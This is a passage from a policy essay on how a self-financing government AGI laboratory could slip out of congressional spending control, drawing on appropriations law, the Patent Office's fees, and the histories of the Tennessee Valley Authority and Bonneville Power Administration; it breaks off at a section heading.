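Having its own fund could also hurt the laboratory in a year of low revenue. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) describes a 1920s dispute over a jail in Nome, Alaska. One statute let officials repair Alaskan jails with court fines and fees, and a later appropriation paid for repairs to federal jails in general. When the fines and fees ran out, officials tried to use the general appropriation. The Comptroller General, the head of GAO, did not allow this because Congress had provided a specific source for Alaskan jails.

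Bagenstos thinks this is a strange way to read two laws that do not conflict, but says it is the mainstream reading. If Congress set up a fund for the laboratory's AI service and sales then collapsed, the laboratory might be unable to keep the service running on its research budget.

**Selling to other agencies.** Under the Economy Act, one agency may buy from another, and the seller may put the payment back into the account that covered the work, but it may charge only the actual cost. If $70 million of the laboratory's sales go to the Defense Department and serving the military costs $28 million, the laboratory may charge only about $28 million, which leaves nothing for the next model. The Defense Department must also decide that no private company could do the job as cheaply or conveniently, which would be hard to argue when Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same thing.

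Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to sign cooperative research agreements with companies and to accept and use a partner's money, staff, services and equipment for the joint work. A laboratory can also do paid research for outsiders, normally charging full cost and only where private facilities are inadequate. These agreements would pay for the research but bring in little profit.

Royalties are more promising. A contractor that runs a government laboratory may keep what it earns from licensing inventions, after expenses, and spend it on the laboratory's research. It keeps everything up to 5% of the laboratory's annual budget and 85% of anything above that. If the whole $100 million were royalty income after expenses, a laboratory with a $1 billion budget would keep the first $50 million and $42.5 million of the rest, leaving $7.5 million for the Treasury.

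But the royalty rule covers inventions, and a laboratory that answers customers' requests on its own computers is selling a service. To come closer to qualifying, it would have to license the model to a private company, which would sell access and pay royalties. That company would hold a copy of the model, which an AGI project concerned about security would strongly want to avoid. It is also doubtful that a trained model counts as an invention.

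**Government corporations.** Congress could instead turn the laboratory into a publicly owned body with its own legal identity and a charter that lets it keep its income. In *Miscellaneous Topics* (2008), a chapter of its manual on appropriations law, GAO describes the central theme of federal fiscal law as a search for balance between executive flexibility and legislative control. In a government corporation, that balance is heavily in favour of flexibility.

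Officials used to set up such corporations without asking Congress, sometimes under state law. In 1933, for example, the Roosevelt administration registered the Commodity Credit Corporation, which supports farm prices, in Delaware. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 ended this practice. Under 31 U.S.C. 9102, an agency may create or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. A president therefore could not lawfully convert the laboratory into such a corporation by executive order, or have the department buy an AI company and run it as an arm of the government.

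The 1945 act also answers three of the four questions for a wholly owned corporation:

- It must keep its money in the Treasury or in a bank that the Treasury approves.
- It must send the president a business-type budget each year, which then goes to Congress.
- It must get the Treasury's approval for the terms and timing of its bonds.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also requires audits of each corporation's accounts. It leaves the appointment and removal of managers to the corporation's charter, and a charter can override the act's other rules as well. The Tennessee Valley Authority's charter, for example, lets it spend its revenue from selling electricity and issue its own bonds. An AGI corporation's charter, which Congress would write once and probably in a hurry, would therefore matter much more than the 1945 act.

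### How the Patent Office lost its fees

The US Patent and Trademark Office has been funded almost entirely by fees since the early 1990s, but Congress set the amount it could spend each year. When fees exceeded that amount, the office could not spend the excess, and Congress in effect used it for other things. By the usual estimate, the office lost about $1 billion this way over two decades, while unexamined applications piled up.

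In 2011 the Senate passed a patent bill that would have given the Patent and Trademark Office a revolving fund, which it could have spent without an annual vote. The leaders of the House budget and appropriations committees objected that Congress would lose oversight of the office. The House replaced the revolving fund with a reserve fund for excess fees, which only the office may use, and only after Congress appropriates the money. Senator Tom Coburn tried to restore the revolving fund but lost 50 to 48.

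Two years later, automatic government-wide budget cuts meant to reduce the deficit held back about $148 million of the office's fees, even though the office was not adding to the deficit.

Congress could do the same to the laboratory by letting it sell $100 million of model access but spend only $70 million, leaving the other $30 million in an account it cannot draw on. Protecting an AGI project from political pressure would require a law forbidding this, and a later Congress could change that law. The patent example also suggests that legislators fight for this power. The patent office did not get its revolving fund even though its rich, well-organised customers wanted it to keep their fees.

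### Gifts of money and compute

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, President Trump announced that a donor he did not name had given $130 million towards the pay of the armed forces. Congress had not passed the year's military appropriations, so the Antideficiency Act prevented the Defense Department from paying the troops in the normal way. The department accepted the money under its general gift authority, which covers gifts for military schools, hospitals, museums, cemeteries and similar institutions, a list that does not obviously include wages.

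The gift was tiny compared with the military payroll, at about $100 for each person on active duty. A larger one would have been far more worrying, because a president with rich enough friends could keep a favoured part of the government running after Congress had declined to fund it.

The Energy Department's secretary may also accept gifts of property that help the department's work. Gifts of money go into the Treasury, and the secretary can spend them from there. The laboratory could therefore use $100 million from a donor more easily than $100 million from its customers. Customers could not relabel their payments as gifts, because they get model access in return.

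AI companies are already giving the department compute. The White House published *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026) as the fact sheet for a summit on 8 October, where 11 companies pledged the $2.4 billion for the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller amounts from six others.

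These companies have promised credits and software tools rather than cash, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The fact sheet gives no delivery period, split among the agencies or valuation method. The valuation method could matter a lot. If Anthropic valued its $150 million at list prices, and the credits cost it 15 cents on the dollar to supply, as serving its customers did in the first half of 2026, the gift would cost it about $22 million.

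An earlier round of pledges did include some money. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million of commitments, including compute credits, access to models and "direct funding".

The published accounts do not settle which legal authority covers these contributions, though there are several candidates. Genesis works partly through cooperative research agreements, as ExecutiveGov reports, and a laboratory may accept a partner's services under those. Some contributions may never reach an agency, because a private body, TechWerx, administers the consortium that brings the companies and laboratories together, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*.

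Amazon's offer looks more like a discount, since its credits will apply to contracts that researchers already have. An arrangement would be doubtful if a company paid a bill that an agency would otherwise have paid from its appropriation, and the agency had no gift statute or research agreement to cover it. This seems quite likely to happen, since more than 15 agencies are taking part and each has its own gift rules.

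Donated compute does not yet replace funding from Congress. The Energy Department's statement, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, ties more than $320 million of Genesis awards to the administration's 2025 tax law and other appropriations. Still, the companies' pledges are large relative to the budgets they supplement. FedScoop put them at $2.4 billion in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. It had earlier reported that the administration requested $7.1 billion for the department's Office of Science, 13% less than FedScoop's figure for fiscal 2026 spending. If the companies delivered everything in one year, their contributions would equal about a third of that request.

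A laboratory that relied on donated compute would owe its independence from Congress to Nvidia and OpenAI. Both companies sell to the government, want things from its regulators, and can stop donating at any time.

### Who would stop an agency that kept the money

If the laboratory simply keeps its $100 million and spends it, GAO can investigate and publish an opinion, but the executive branch does not have to follow it. When GAO and the Justice Department's lawyers disagree about the law, agencies follow the Justice Department. GAO can sue to release money that a president withholds, but that power does not cover an agency that spends too much. The official who approves an illegal payment may have to repay it personally, which makes officials careful as long as they expect someone to enforce the rule.

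Courts rarely help control agency spending. Someone who sues must show a personal injury, and in 1974 the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who wanted to see the Central Intelligence Agency's accounts. It would probably turn away a citizen who objected to the money a secret AGI project held. The court has also held that when Congress provides a lump sum, courts generally cannot review how an agency divides it. The legal scholar Matthew Lawrence has argued that this holding fits badly with the rest of administrative law. In 2025 the court sent disputes over cancelled federal grants towards the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money years later but is of little use to someone who needs a programme to continue.

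A business rival would have a better chance in court. In 1996 a travel company won a case against the Defense Department, which had asked travel agents to pay fees into a recreation fund for troops. The appeals court held that the fees belonged in the Treasury. An AI company that lost customers to the laboratory could make the same argument about the laboratory's revenue, though it might be reluctant to sue a government that was also its customer and regulator.

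Bagenstos explains that the system has managed with little litigation because agencies obey the spending rules, even obscure ones, knowing that they must ask Congress for money again next year and that the appropriations committees can punish them. He thinks this arrangement is now breaking down. On his account, the second Trump administration has withheld appropriated money on a massive scale, ignored a law requiring it to publish its spending instructions to agencies, and removed or sidelined officials who would have objected. GAO has found several violations, and the committees have mostly done nothing.

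He doubts that courts can fix this, because many spending disputes are not cases they can hear and such disputes tend to need bargaining between the branches. He wants Congress to take back its power and proposes changes to the law to help it do so.

A self-financing AGI project would weaken Congress's control over spending even if Congress became willing to assert it again. If Bagenstos is right that agencies obey spending rules because they fear for next year's appropriation, a project that does not need one would still be bound by the rules but would have much less reason to obey them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control such a project with spending rules alone.

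Congress could try to attach conditions to the project through another spending bill, but courts and GAO presume that a condition in an appropriations act lasts only for the fiscal year the act covers. Bagenstos cites a housing case in which Congress had written in an appropriations act that no funds in it "or any other Act" could "hereafter" go to a certain use. A federal appeals court still held that the ban covered only 1999.

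Courts are especially reluctant to read an appropriations act as repealing a standing law that it does not mention. The law that let the project keep its income would therefore stay in force, while conditions that Congress set in appropriations acts would lapse each year unless it renewed them or stated very clearly that they were permanent.

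## The Tennessee Valley Authority and its power bonds

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that sells electricity to more than 10 million people in seven states. Since 1959, a standing law has let it keep its income. The TVA brings in more than $14 billion a year, according to Everett in *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*, and gets no annual appropriation. Its history therefore shows what control Congress gives up when it lets a public body fund itself from sales, and who gains that control.

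### Why TVA wanted its own money

Congress created TVA in 1933 mainly to control floods, improve navigation and make use of a wartime dam and munitions works at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Producing electricity was a secondary purpose, and *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024) describes how it became the main one. By 1945 TVA had 26 dams, and about three-quarters of their output went to the war effort. Demand then outgrew what the rivers could supply, and from 1949 President Truman and a Democratic Congress funded nine coal-fired plants.

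Nearby private utilities feared a government-backed competitor. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, called TVA an example of "creeping socialism" and complained that taxpayers everywhere would be "forever committed to providing cheap power" for one region.

In 1954 the Eisenhower administration declined to ask Congress for a new TVA plant near Memphis. Instead, it had the Atomic Energy Commission, a large TVA customer, sign a contract with a private group led by two utility executives, Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates. Their company would build a plant in Arkansas and feed its electricity into TVA's system, to replace what TVA was sending to the commission. The Dixon-Yates contract became a scandal when it emerged that a banker who had advised the government on it also worked for the firm arranging the financing. Memphis decided to build its own plant, and Eisenhower cancelled the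 contract in 1955.

The affair showed TVA that annual appropriations made it dependent on the president as well as Congress, since the president decides what to request. A president who disliked TVA could stop its growth without a new law. TVA began to press for the right to issue bonds.

### The 1959 bargain

Section 15d, which Congress added to TVA's charter in August 1959, lets TVA sell bonds to build, buy or improve power plants and transmission lines (U.S. Code, 2024). It limits the total outstanding at any one time, and the first limit was $750 million.

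TVA may repay the bonds only from its "net power proceeds", which are its electricity income minus running costs and the payments it makes to states and counties in place of taxes. If TVA took in $14 billion and spent $10 billion on fuel, staff, upkeep and those payments, lenders would have a claim on the remaining $4 billion. If that were not enough to repay them, the Treasury would not have to make up the difference, because the United States does not guarantee the bonds.

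To protect the lenders, the board must charge enough to cover running costs, debt payments and whatever TVA owes the Treasury. It may add a margin for new investment, although the charter also calls for rates "as low as are feasible". In every five-year period, TVA must spend at least as much on paying off capital debts or investing in power assets as its plants lose in value. This makes it hard for a board to let the system deteriorate and spend the money on something else.

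TVA also had to repay the Treasury for plants that taxpayers had already bought. Each year it owed interest on the outstanding sum, at the government's own average rate, and part of the principal. The minimum principal payment was $10 million a year at first and $20 million from the eleventh year, until TVA had repaid $1 billion. It finished in 2014, according to TVA's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to investors. The minimum payments did not rise with inflation, so they became easier to meet over time, and the Treasury ranked behind the bondholders throughout.

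In exchange, the private utilities got a limit on TVA's territory, which people in the valley call the Fence. TVA may not supply electricity outside the area it served on 1 July 1957, except for a narrow strip around the edge. Eisenhower told TVA's directors that utility presidents were calling him at night and "would give me a golf course in Georgia if I would sign it".

The bill that Congress passed also had a clause that would have let legislators veto each new plant before construction began. Eisenhower thought it intruded on his powers, but he signed the bill on 6 August because TVA's chairman promised him that Congress would remove the clause. Congress deleted it eight days later, which left the borrowing ceiling as the main financial control Congress had over TVA's power business.

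The rest of section 15d keeps the executive away from the money:

- **Cash.** TVA may deposit its power income in any Federal Reserve Bank or any commercial bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System.
- **Spending.** The board approves the budget. The president's budget office cannot ration the income over the year, as it does with most agencies' funds.
- **Borrowing.** The board decides, below the ceiling. The Treasury must approve only the timing of each bond issue and the maximum interest rate.

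Even the Treasury's power to approve TVA's bonds is limited. If the Treasury Secretary does not approve an issue within seven working days, TVA can require the Treasury to lend it the money, up to $150 million, for up to a year. If they still disagree after eight months, TVA may sell enough bonds to repay that loan without the Secretary's approval.

### How well the ceiling worked

A borrowing ceiling means that a project's supporters, rather than its opponents, must get the legislature to act. If Congress does nothing, TVA can keep running on its sales indefinitely, but its growth is limited because each increase in the ceiling needs a new law. On paper, this gives Congress much the same power over TVA's expansion as an appropriation would, though Congress uses it only every few years.

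Congress raised the ceiling whenever TVA approached it, increasing it fortyfold in twenty years. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code record increases to $1.75 billion in 1966, $5 billion in 1970 and $15 billion in 1975, and Congress doubled the limit to $30 billion in 1979. Neuburger gives $3.5 billion for 1970, but a hearing that year before the House Subcommittee on Flood Control also concerned a rise to $5 billion.

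Most of the people who asked for the increases came from places that benefited. Eight of the nine U.S. Senate sponsors of the 1966 bill represented Alabama, Tennessee, Kentucky or Mississippi, all of which TVA serves. Robert Jones of Alabama, who chaired the 1970 House hearing, had helped to introduce the original bond bill. He said the committee had always expected to review the first limit after five to seven years. Legislators from other states had little reason to object, since the bonds cost their voters nothing that year.

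The timing of the requests also favoured TVA. By 1975 its debts and commitments together were about to reach $5 billion, according to a White House memorandum in the Ford Library. TVA had therefore already promised much of the money when it asked to borrow more, and a refusal would have left Congress with half-built plants. The committee papers named the projects that the new borrowing would pay for, but the law itself only raised the borrowing limit, so TVA could cancel those projects or spend more on them without returning to Congress.

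The debates at least gave critics a chance to be heard. In 1979 Senator Edmund Muskie used one to attack TVA as one of the country's largest polluters. Witnesses from a local energy group complained that there had been no public hearing in the valley on the increase, and said, "We are going to be the ones who are stuck with the bill." Congress doubled the limit despite the criticism.

Congress has not raised the $30 billion ceiling on TVA's bonds since 1979, and inflation has cut its real value by more than three quarters. TVA's debt peaked at $27.4 billion in 1997, close to the limit, and fell to $19.5 billion by 2023. The ceiling may have encouraged this reduction, but TVA also wanted to cut debt because it feared that Congress would open its territory to cheaper competitors.

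The debt ceiling is starting to matter again. TVA had $24.9 billion of financing obligations on 30 June 2026, according to its *Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Earnings Webcast* (2026), and plans more than $13 billion of capital spending over three years. Its operations brought in $1.9 billion of cash in the nine months to June, or about $2.5 billion a year. At that pace, three years of cash would cover $7.5 billion of the plan and leave $5.5 billion to borrow, slightly more than the $5.1 billion gap between those obligations and the ceiling. TVA would probably need to borrow less than this because of summer sales. But in its latest long-term plan, TVA says the region will need 11 to 32 gigawatts of new capacity by 2040. At $2 billion a gigawatt, a rough figure for gas plants, even the low end would cost $22 billion.

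TVA can get round the ceiling by leasing. In 2026 it raised $2 billion for a gas plant at Cumberland, Tennessee, through a lease in which a separate entity borrows the money and TVA pays to use the plant. TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations*, a note to its accounts, lists only power bonds and short-term discount notes as bonds under the $30 billion limit, which implies that the lease does not count. The $24.9 billion includes such lease debts, so TVA has more room under the ceiling than subtracting that figure from $30 billion suggests. Congress made this possible by capping bonds and expressly allowing leases. An AGI project could get round a similar cap through its computing contracts.

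### Seventeen reactors

Within seven years of the bond law, TVA had started one of the most ambitious nuclear programmes in the country. Household demand in its territory had quadrupled between 1950 and 1960, and TVA expected total demand to double again by 1968. It announced seven nuclear plants with 17 reactors and about 19 gigawatts of capacity, more than all its coal and hydroelectric plants combined.

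| Plant | Reactors planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | 3 | first reactor in 1974, three years late |
| Sequoyah | 2 | complete by 1982, eight years late |
| Watts Bar | 2 | one in 1996, the other in 2016 |
| Bellefonte | 2 | TVA gave up in 2021 |
| Hartsville | 4 | cancelled by 1984 |
| Phipps Bend | 2 | cancelled by 1984 |
| Yellow Creek | 2 | cancelled by 1984 |

The forecast was wrong because the energy crisis of the 1970s cut demand across the country. At the same time, inflation and safety problems were making reactors more expensive. By 1977 the estimated costs of Browns Ferry and Sequoyah had tripled, and those of Watts Bar and Bellefonte had doubled. TVA's debt rose from less than $5 billion in 1975 to $17 billion in late 1980. Ten of the 17 reactors never produced electricity.

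Customers paid for this through their bills. TVA raised household rates for the first time in 1967, then raised rates by 23% in 1970, by 9% in 1972 and at least seven more times in the 1980s. It blamed the earlier increases partly on coal prices and interest rates, and most of the later ones on the nuclear programme. No court may review TVA's rates, and no state or other federal regulator has to approve them.

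TVA's customers could not easily leave, either. TVA sells mostly to local power companies, the town utilities and rural cooperatives that deliver electricity to homes. Each must buy nearly all its power from TVA, which refuses to carry other producers' electricity to buyers inside the Fence. In 2021 four of these companies asked federal regulators to make TVA carry it, and lost. By September 2025, 148 of the 153 had signed contracts that take 20 years to end. A state with a legal monopoly on advanced AI could recover the cost of a failed training run in the same way, but only from customers who had no open-weight model to turn to.

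Congress could have refused to raise the ceiling on TVA's bonds, but it raised it. GAO warned in 1995 that TVA's finances put its long-term survival in question, but TVA had already spent most of the money, and GAO can only advise. Lenders could have refused to lend, but they had little reason to. TVA's charter required it to charge rates high enough to repay them, and they expected the government to step in even though the law says it does not guarantee the bonds. In 2023 the rating agency Moody's still gave TVA its top grade, including one notch for the likelihood of a federal rescue.

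TVA's own board stopped the programme. The new president, Jimmy Carter, chose S. David Freeman, an advocate of energy conservation, as chairman, and the board cancelled reactors over the next few years. Demand had fallen so far that another chairman might have done the same. Safety regulators also had some power, since TVA needs a licence for each reactor. In 1985 TVA shut all five of its working reactors over safety problems, and none ran again until 1988.

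### Cheap power and weak oversight

TVA's defenders can point to its retail electricity rates, which Everett reports are lower than those in 80% of the country. TVA also planned decades ahead, which would have been hard if it had depended on yearly votes. Its seven working reactors, which supplied a third of its electricity in 2025, would have been difficult to build on yearly funding. Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (2025) says that the power system had returned more than $2.5 billion to the Treasury by the early 1990s.

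TVA's low electricity rates come only partly from self-financing. TVA started with dams that taxpayers had bought, its bonds are exempt from most state and local taxes, and lenders charge it less because they expect the government to rescue it. It would have had the dams and the tax exemption under annual appropriations too. The argument that self-financing allows long-term planning is stronger, but long plans also commit an agency to its mistakes, and TVA's forecast in the 1960s was a very large one.

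Critics say self-financing removed the discipline that would have caught the problems in TVA's nuclear programme. In the 1990s Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* called TVA's nuclear troubles and debts symptoms of a deeper "structural disorder". Neuburger argues that Congress kept raising TVA's borrowing limit without much scrutiny of whether the programme was sensible. These criticisms are mostly right, but annual appropriations would not necessarily have done better. Private utilities answered to state regulators and shareholders, but they still cancelled dozens of reactors in the same period after making similar forecasts. Members of Congress from the valley wanted the jobs and the electricity, and might well have voted for the reactors every year.

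TVA has an inspector general, and it files public accounts that an outside firm audits. The inspector general's office identified more than $31.4 million of questionable costs, recoveries and savings in six months of 2025, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority*, a federal listing of its reports. Auditors and inspectors can find waste, but they cannot stop a board from building the wrong thing. Congress could have done so in the 1970s, but the evidence of trouble ahead was mostly about future demand, which few people in Congress were in a position to judge. Legislators would find it harder still to judge whether an AGI project needed its next $30 billion of computing capacity.

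### The president and the board

In 1999 Congress ended TVA's last annual appropriations, which had paid for flood control, navigation and other work outside the power business. TVA's own history says that self-financing had turned it from "a perennial political football" into a permanent part of American life. If earning its own income protected a public body from politics, TVA should have been safe from then on.

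TVA's weak point is how its managers are appointed and removed. The president appoints the nine board members with the Senate's consent, and at least seven must live in the area TVA serves, according to the U.S. Code (2008). The directors serve five-year terms and hire the chief executive. The charter does not require the president to give a reason for dismissing a director. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed TVA's first chairman in 1938, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The charter also lets Congress remove a director by a vote of both houses, without the president, but later Supreme Court decisions make it doubtful that Congress still could.

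In August 2020 President Trump dismissed TVA's chairman, James Thompson, and another director, Richard Howorth. He objected to TVA's plan to give information technology jobs to companies that used foreign workers, and to the chief executive's pay of about $8 million. TVA dropped the plan within days, even though it did not depend on the White House for money.

Trump dismissed three more directors between March and June 2025, leaving three on a board that needs five to make major decisions. Beecher Local's *TVA reports solid financial results, acknowledges resource plan delays* (2026) reports that the board went nine months without enough members. T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* reports that the Senate confirmed four of Trump's nominees in December and that they took their seats in January 2026. One of them, Mitch Graves, now chairs the board.

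At its first meeting with a quorum, in February, the new board voted to keep open the coal plants at Kingston and Cumberland, which TVA had formally decided in 2023 and 2024 to close. It also removed renewable energy and diversity policies from its plan and agreed to supply Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Directors thanked the Trump administration for making the change possible, according to WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). TVA said it needed the plants because demand was growing, and data centres are driving up its sales. It had also begun to reconsider the closures before the new directors arrived, partly in response to Trump's executive orders. The dismissals may therefore not have caused the reversal on their own, but after them the board was unlikely to resist it.

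Don Moul, who had become TVA's chief executive in April 2025, announced a year later that he would retire, and the board chose Mike Skaggs as his temporary replacement. In August Skaggs told investors that TVA had been working closely with the administration "to ensure we are working toward the same objectives". Everett reports that the board made his appointment permanent on 12 November.

The administration has also begun to give TVA money. In June 2026 the Energy Department awarded it $46 million for the Cumberland coal plant, on top of earlier grants for power lines and new reactors. The sum is tiny compared with TVA's income, and the administration did not need it to get its way. But TVA, which Congress stopped funding in 1999, now receives federal money again, and this time the executive chooses which projects get it.

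TVA's independence from annual votes may even have made the takeover easier. The president did not have to ask Congress for money to change its direction, and Congress had no yearly funding bill it could use to object. For an AGI project, this would be a reason for the founding law to protect directors from dismissal, although it is uncertain how far the courts would let Congress bind the president this way.

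The Senate has some power over TVA because it must confirm new directors. The terms of two members, Arthur Graham and Bobby Klein, ended in May 2026, and they may stay only until 3 January 2027. Trump has renominated Graham and chosen Lee Beaman to replace Klein, but by early November the Senate committee had not scheduled hearings, according to WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026). If the Senate confirms nobody in time, the board will have four members, one short of a quorum.

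Without a quorum, TVA can continue routine work and programmes the board has already approved, but the board cannot start new ones or change course. A senator who delays board nominees can therefore block new plans but not stop existing ones. An electricity company can run like that for months without much harm. An AGI project whose board lacked a quorum would keep selling access and training models under its old instructions, and the board could not order it to stop.

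## The Bonneville Power Administration and its revolving fund

The Bonneville Power Administration is an office inside the Energy Department, so a president who wants to redirect it has no board to replace. It sells electricity from 31 federal dams in the Pacific Northwest and runs about three-quarters of the region's high-voltage lines. Most of its customers are town utilities, public utility districts and rural cooperatives, which resell the power to homes and businesses. Like TVA, Bonneville funds itself through its sales, but it is not a separate legal entity.

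### A fund inside the Treasury

At first Bonneville could spend almost none of its revenue without an appropriation from Congress. Its founding law of 1937, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), sent its receipts to the Treasury's general account and let the administrator draw on only $500,000 for emergencies. By the early 1970s the power lines urgently needed upgrades that would take years, and annual appropriations were an unreliable way to pay for them. In 1974 Congress passed the Federal Columbia River Transmission System Act, which gave Bonneville a revolving fund.

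The act, in the U.S. Code's *Schedules of rates and charges for sale of Federal power* and the sections after it, places the fund in the Treasury. All of Bonneville's receipts and borrowings go into the fund, and the administrator may spend from it "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". But Bonneville must send Congress a budget each year, and any appropriations act may limit or direct its spending. GAO audits the accounts.

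The White House budget office approves how much Bonneville may commit from this fund each year, a control it does not have over TVA's power income. Its approval, or apportionment, for fiscal 2022, which the tracking site OpenOMB publishes as *Bonneville Power Administration Fund*, was based on $3.9 billion in collections and $826 million in borrowing authority. It also restored $7.4 million that automatic budget cuts had withheld the year before. Bonneville can therefore temporarily lose the use of its own earnings, much as the Patent Office did.

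Since 1988 another law has let Bonneville take on obligations "in excess of borrowing authority and cash" in the fund. The hypothetical laboratory would need a similar clause to order chips against revenue from next year's contracts.

### Borrowing from the Treasury

Bonneville sells its bonds to the Treasury, not to private investors. The Treasury Secretary sets the terms and charges roughly the interest rate that government corporations pay in the market. If Bonneville misses a scheduled repayment through its own fault, the Secretary may raise the rate by up to one percentage point for each year it does so.

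Congress set the ceiling on this borrowing at $1.25 billion in 1974. Another $1.25 billion, reserved for energy saving and renewable power, was to become available after October 1981 as appropriations acts released it. The ceiling had risen to $4.45 billion by 2005, but the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, calculated that inflation alone would have raised the original limit to $3.9 billion. By 2018 the ceiling was $7.70 billion and Bonneville owed $5.53 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Power Marketing Administrations*.

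The 2021 infrastructure law raised Bonneville's borrowing limit from $7.7 billion to $17.7 billion. According to Bonneville Power Administration's *Debt Management*, $6 billion of the increase was available immediately, and the other $4 billion becomes available in fiscal 2028. The working limit is $13.7 billion until then, and it will rise without another vote in Congress. Congress raised the limit as one item in a very large bill, which few members would have voted down because of a power agency in the Northwest.

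### Who sets the price

Bonneville's administrator proposes rates, holds hearings, takes comments and then decides. By law the rates must be as low as sound business principles allow, but high enough to cover costs and repay debts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power sales, reviews the rates to check that they are high enough to repay the Treasury on schedule, so its review mainly protects taxpayers. Bonneville sets its rates to have a 97.5% chance of making each year's Treasury payment.

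In September 2026 Bonneville proposed a 6.3% rate increase, with a final decision due by 18 December. A court had ordered it to spill water over dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers instead of running it through the turbines, which left it with less electricity to sell. Lane Electric Cooperative buys all its power from Bonneville and spends 38% of its budget on that power, according to KLCC's *Utilities say upcoming rate change by Bonneville Power Administration likely means higher* (2026). The court was able to restrict what a self-financing agency sells, but the agency's customers will probably pay for the restriction.

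### Five nuclear plants

In the 1960s Bonneville expected the region to run out of good dam sites by 1975 and wanted nuclear plants next, but federal law did not let it build them. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which 17 public utilities had formed in 1957, was willing to build them but could not borrow enough on the credit of small utilities. Bonneville responded with an arrangement called net billing, whose history the Northwest Power and Conservation Council tells in detail.

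Gary Miller, an employee of the Supply System's successor, gave the example of a utility that owed $15,000 a month for its share of a plant and $20,000 a month to Bonneville for electricity. It would pay the Supply System $15,000 and Bonneville $5,000. If its share of the plant rose to $18,000, it would pay Bonneville $2,000. The utility would pay $20,000 in total either way, and Bonneville made up the difference by raising its rates for everyone. Bonneville had to keep paying even if the Supply System never finished the plant.

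Congress approved net billing for a first group of plants, including the Supply System's first three. New tax rules in 1972 ruled out net billing for later projects, so 88 utilities took on the risk of plants 4 and 5 themselves, promising to pay whether or not the plants ever ran.

Bonneville did not guarantee those two plants, but it pushed its customers to sign. In June 1976 it gave them formal notice that it might be unable to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. The next month, a study Bonneville had commissioned found that saving energy could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power. Bonneville held the study back until October, after the utilities had signed. Seattle, which had commissioned its own study, did not join.

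| Plant | Who backed the bonds | Early estimate | Later figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bonneville | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | halted 1982, cancelled 1994 |
| 2 | Bonneville | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | running since 1984 |
| 3 | Bonneville, for 70% | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | halted 1983, cancelled 1994 |
| 4 | 88 utilities | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | abandoned 1982 |
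| 5 | 88 utilities, for 90% | $1.3 billion | $6.2 billion | abandoned 1982 |

The Supply System designed the plants while it was building them, so it often had to tear out finished work. It also borrowed to pay the interest on its earlier debt, and by early 1981 that interest took 45 cents of every new dollar it borrowed for plants 4 and 5. That summer its bankers refused to continue unless the utilities helped to pay, and the utilities refused. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's utilities had never had the legal power to sign the contracts. Two months later the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

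Investors in the first three plants were paid because the courts upheld net billing. Bonneville's customers paid through higher rates, which rose by 107% in December 1979, 61% in 1981, 54% in 1982 and 22% in 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. Only one of the three plants has ever produced electricity, but Bonneville still paid $592 million towards their debts in 2020 and will not finish paying until 2044.

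### Commitments without a vote

Before Congress approved net billing, Bonneville's administrator had estimated that seven plants would cost $1.7 billion in total. The contracts then bound Bonneville to cover its share of each plant's annual costs, however high they went, and left the Supply System in charge of construction. According to the table, the cost of the three plants Bonneville backed rose from about $2.9 billion to $12.1 billion without needing another vote.

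The borrowing ceiling covers only what Bonneville owes the Treasury on its bonds, so it did not limit the agency's total debt. In September 2004 Bonneville carried $13.1 billion of debt, and only $2.9 billion of it counted toward the ceiling. Nuclear plants accounted for $6.1 billion of the rest. Bonneville had also begun to lease a transmission line that another company built by issuing $119.6 million in bonds. President George W. Bush proposed in 2005 to count new debts of this kind under the ceiling. The regional council objected that this would take away one of the few ways Bonneville could keep investing.

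An AGI authority that promised to cover a data-centre builder's costs would take a bigger risk than TVA does with its fixed leases, because the final cost would be unknown when it made the promise. To make its ceiling effective, a legislature would have to count such guarantees toward it and require a new vote when the estimates rise.

Congress responded late to the nuclear programme. The utilities wanted a law that let Bonneville buy the output of plants 4 and 5. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 allowed this only if Bonneville first showed a new regional council that it had already obtained cheaper resources, above all energy savings, and the council then approved. The governors of Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington appoint the council's members.

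The council draws up its own forecast and plan every five years. The draft of August 2026 calls for 11 gigawatts of new generation by 2032, partly for data centres, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Federal energy council recommends big push to generate more power* (2026). Congress had no such independent forecast when TVA ordered its 17 reactors. The council is a good check on expensive projects, but a poor one on growth because it represents the region that uses the electricity and wants Bonneville to be able to borrow more. In 2005 it complained that the borrowing cap "has replaced the appropriations process as an impediment to investment".

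### Attempts to sell Bonneville or raise its prices

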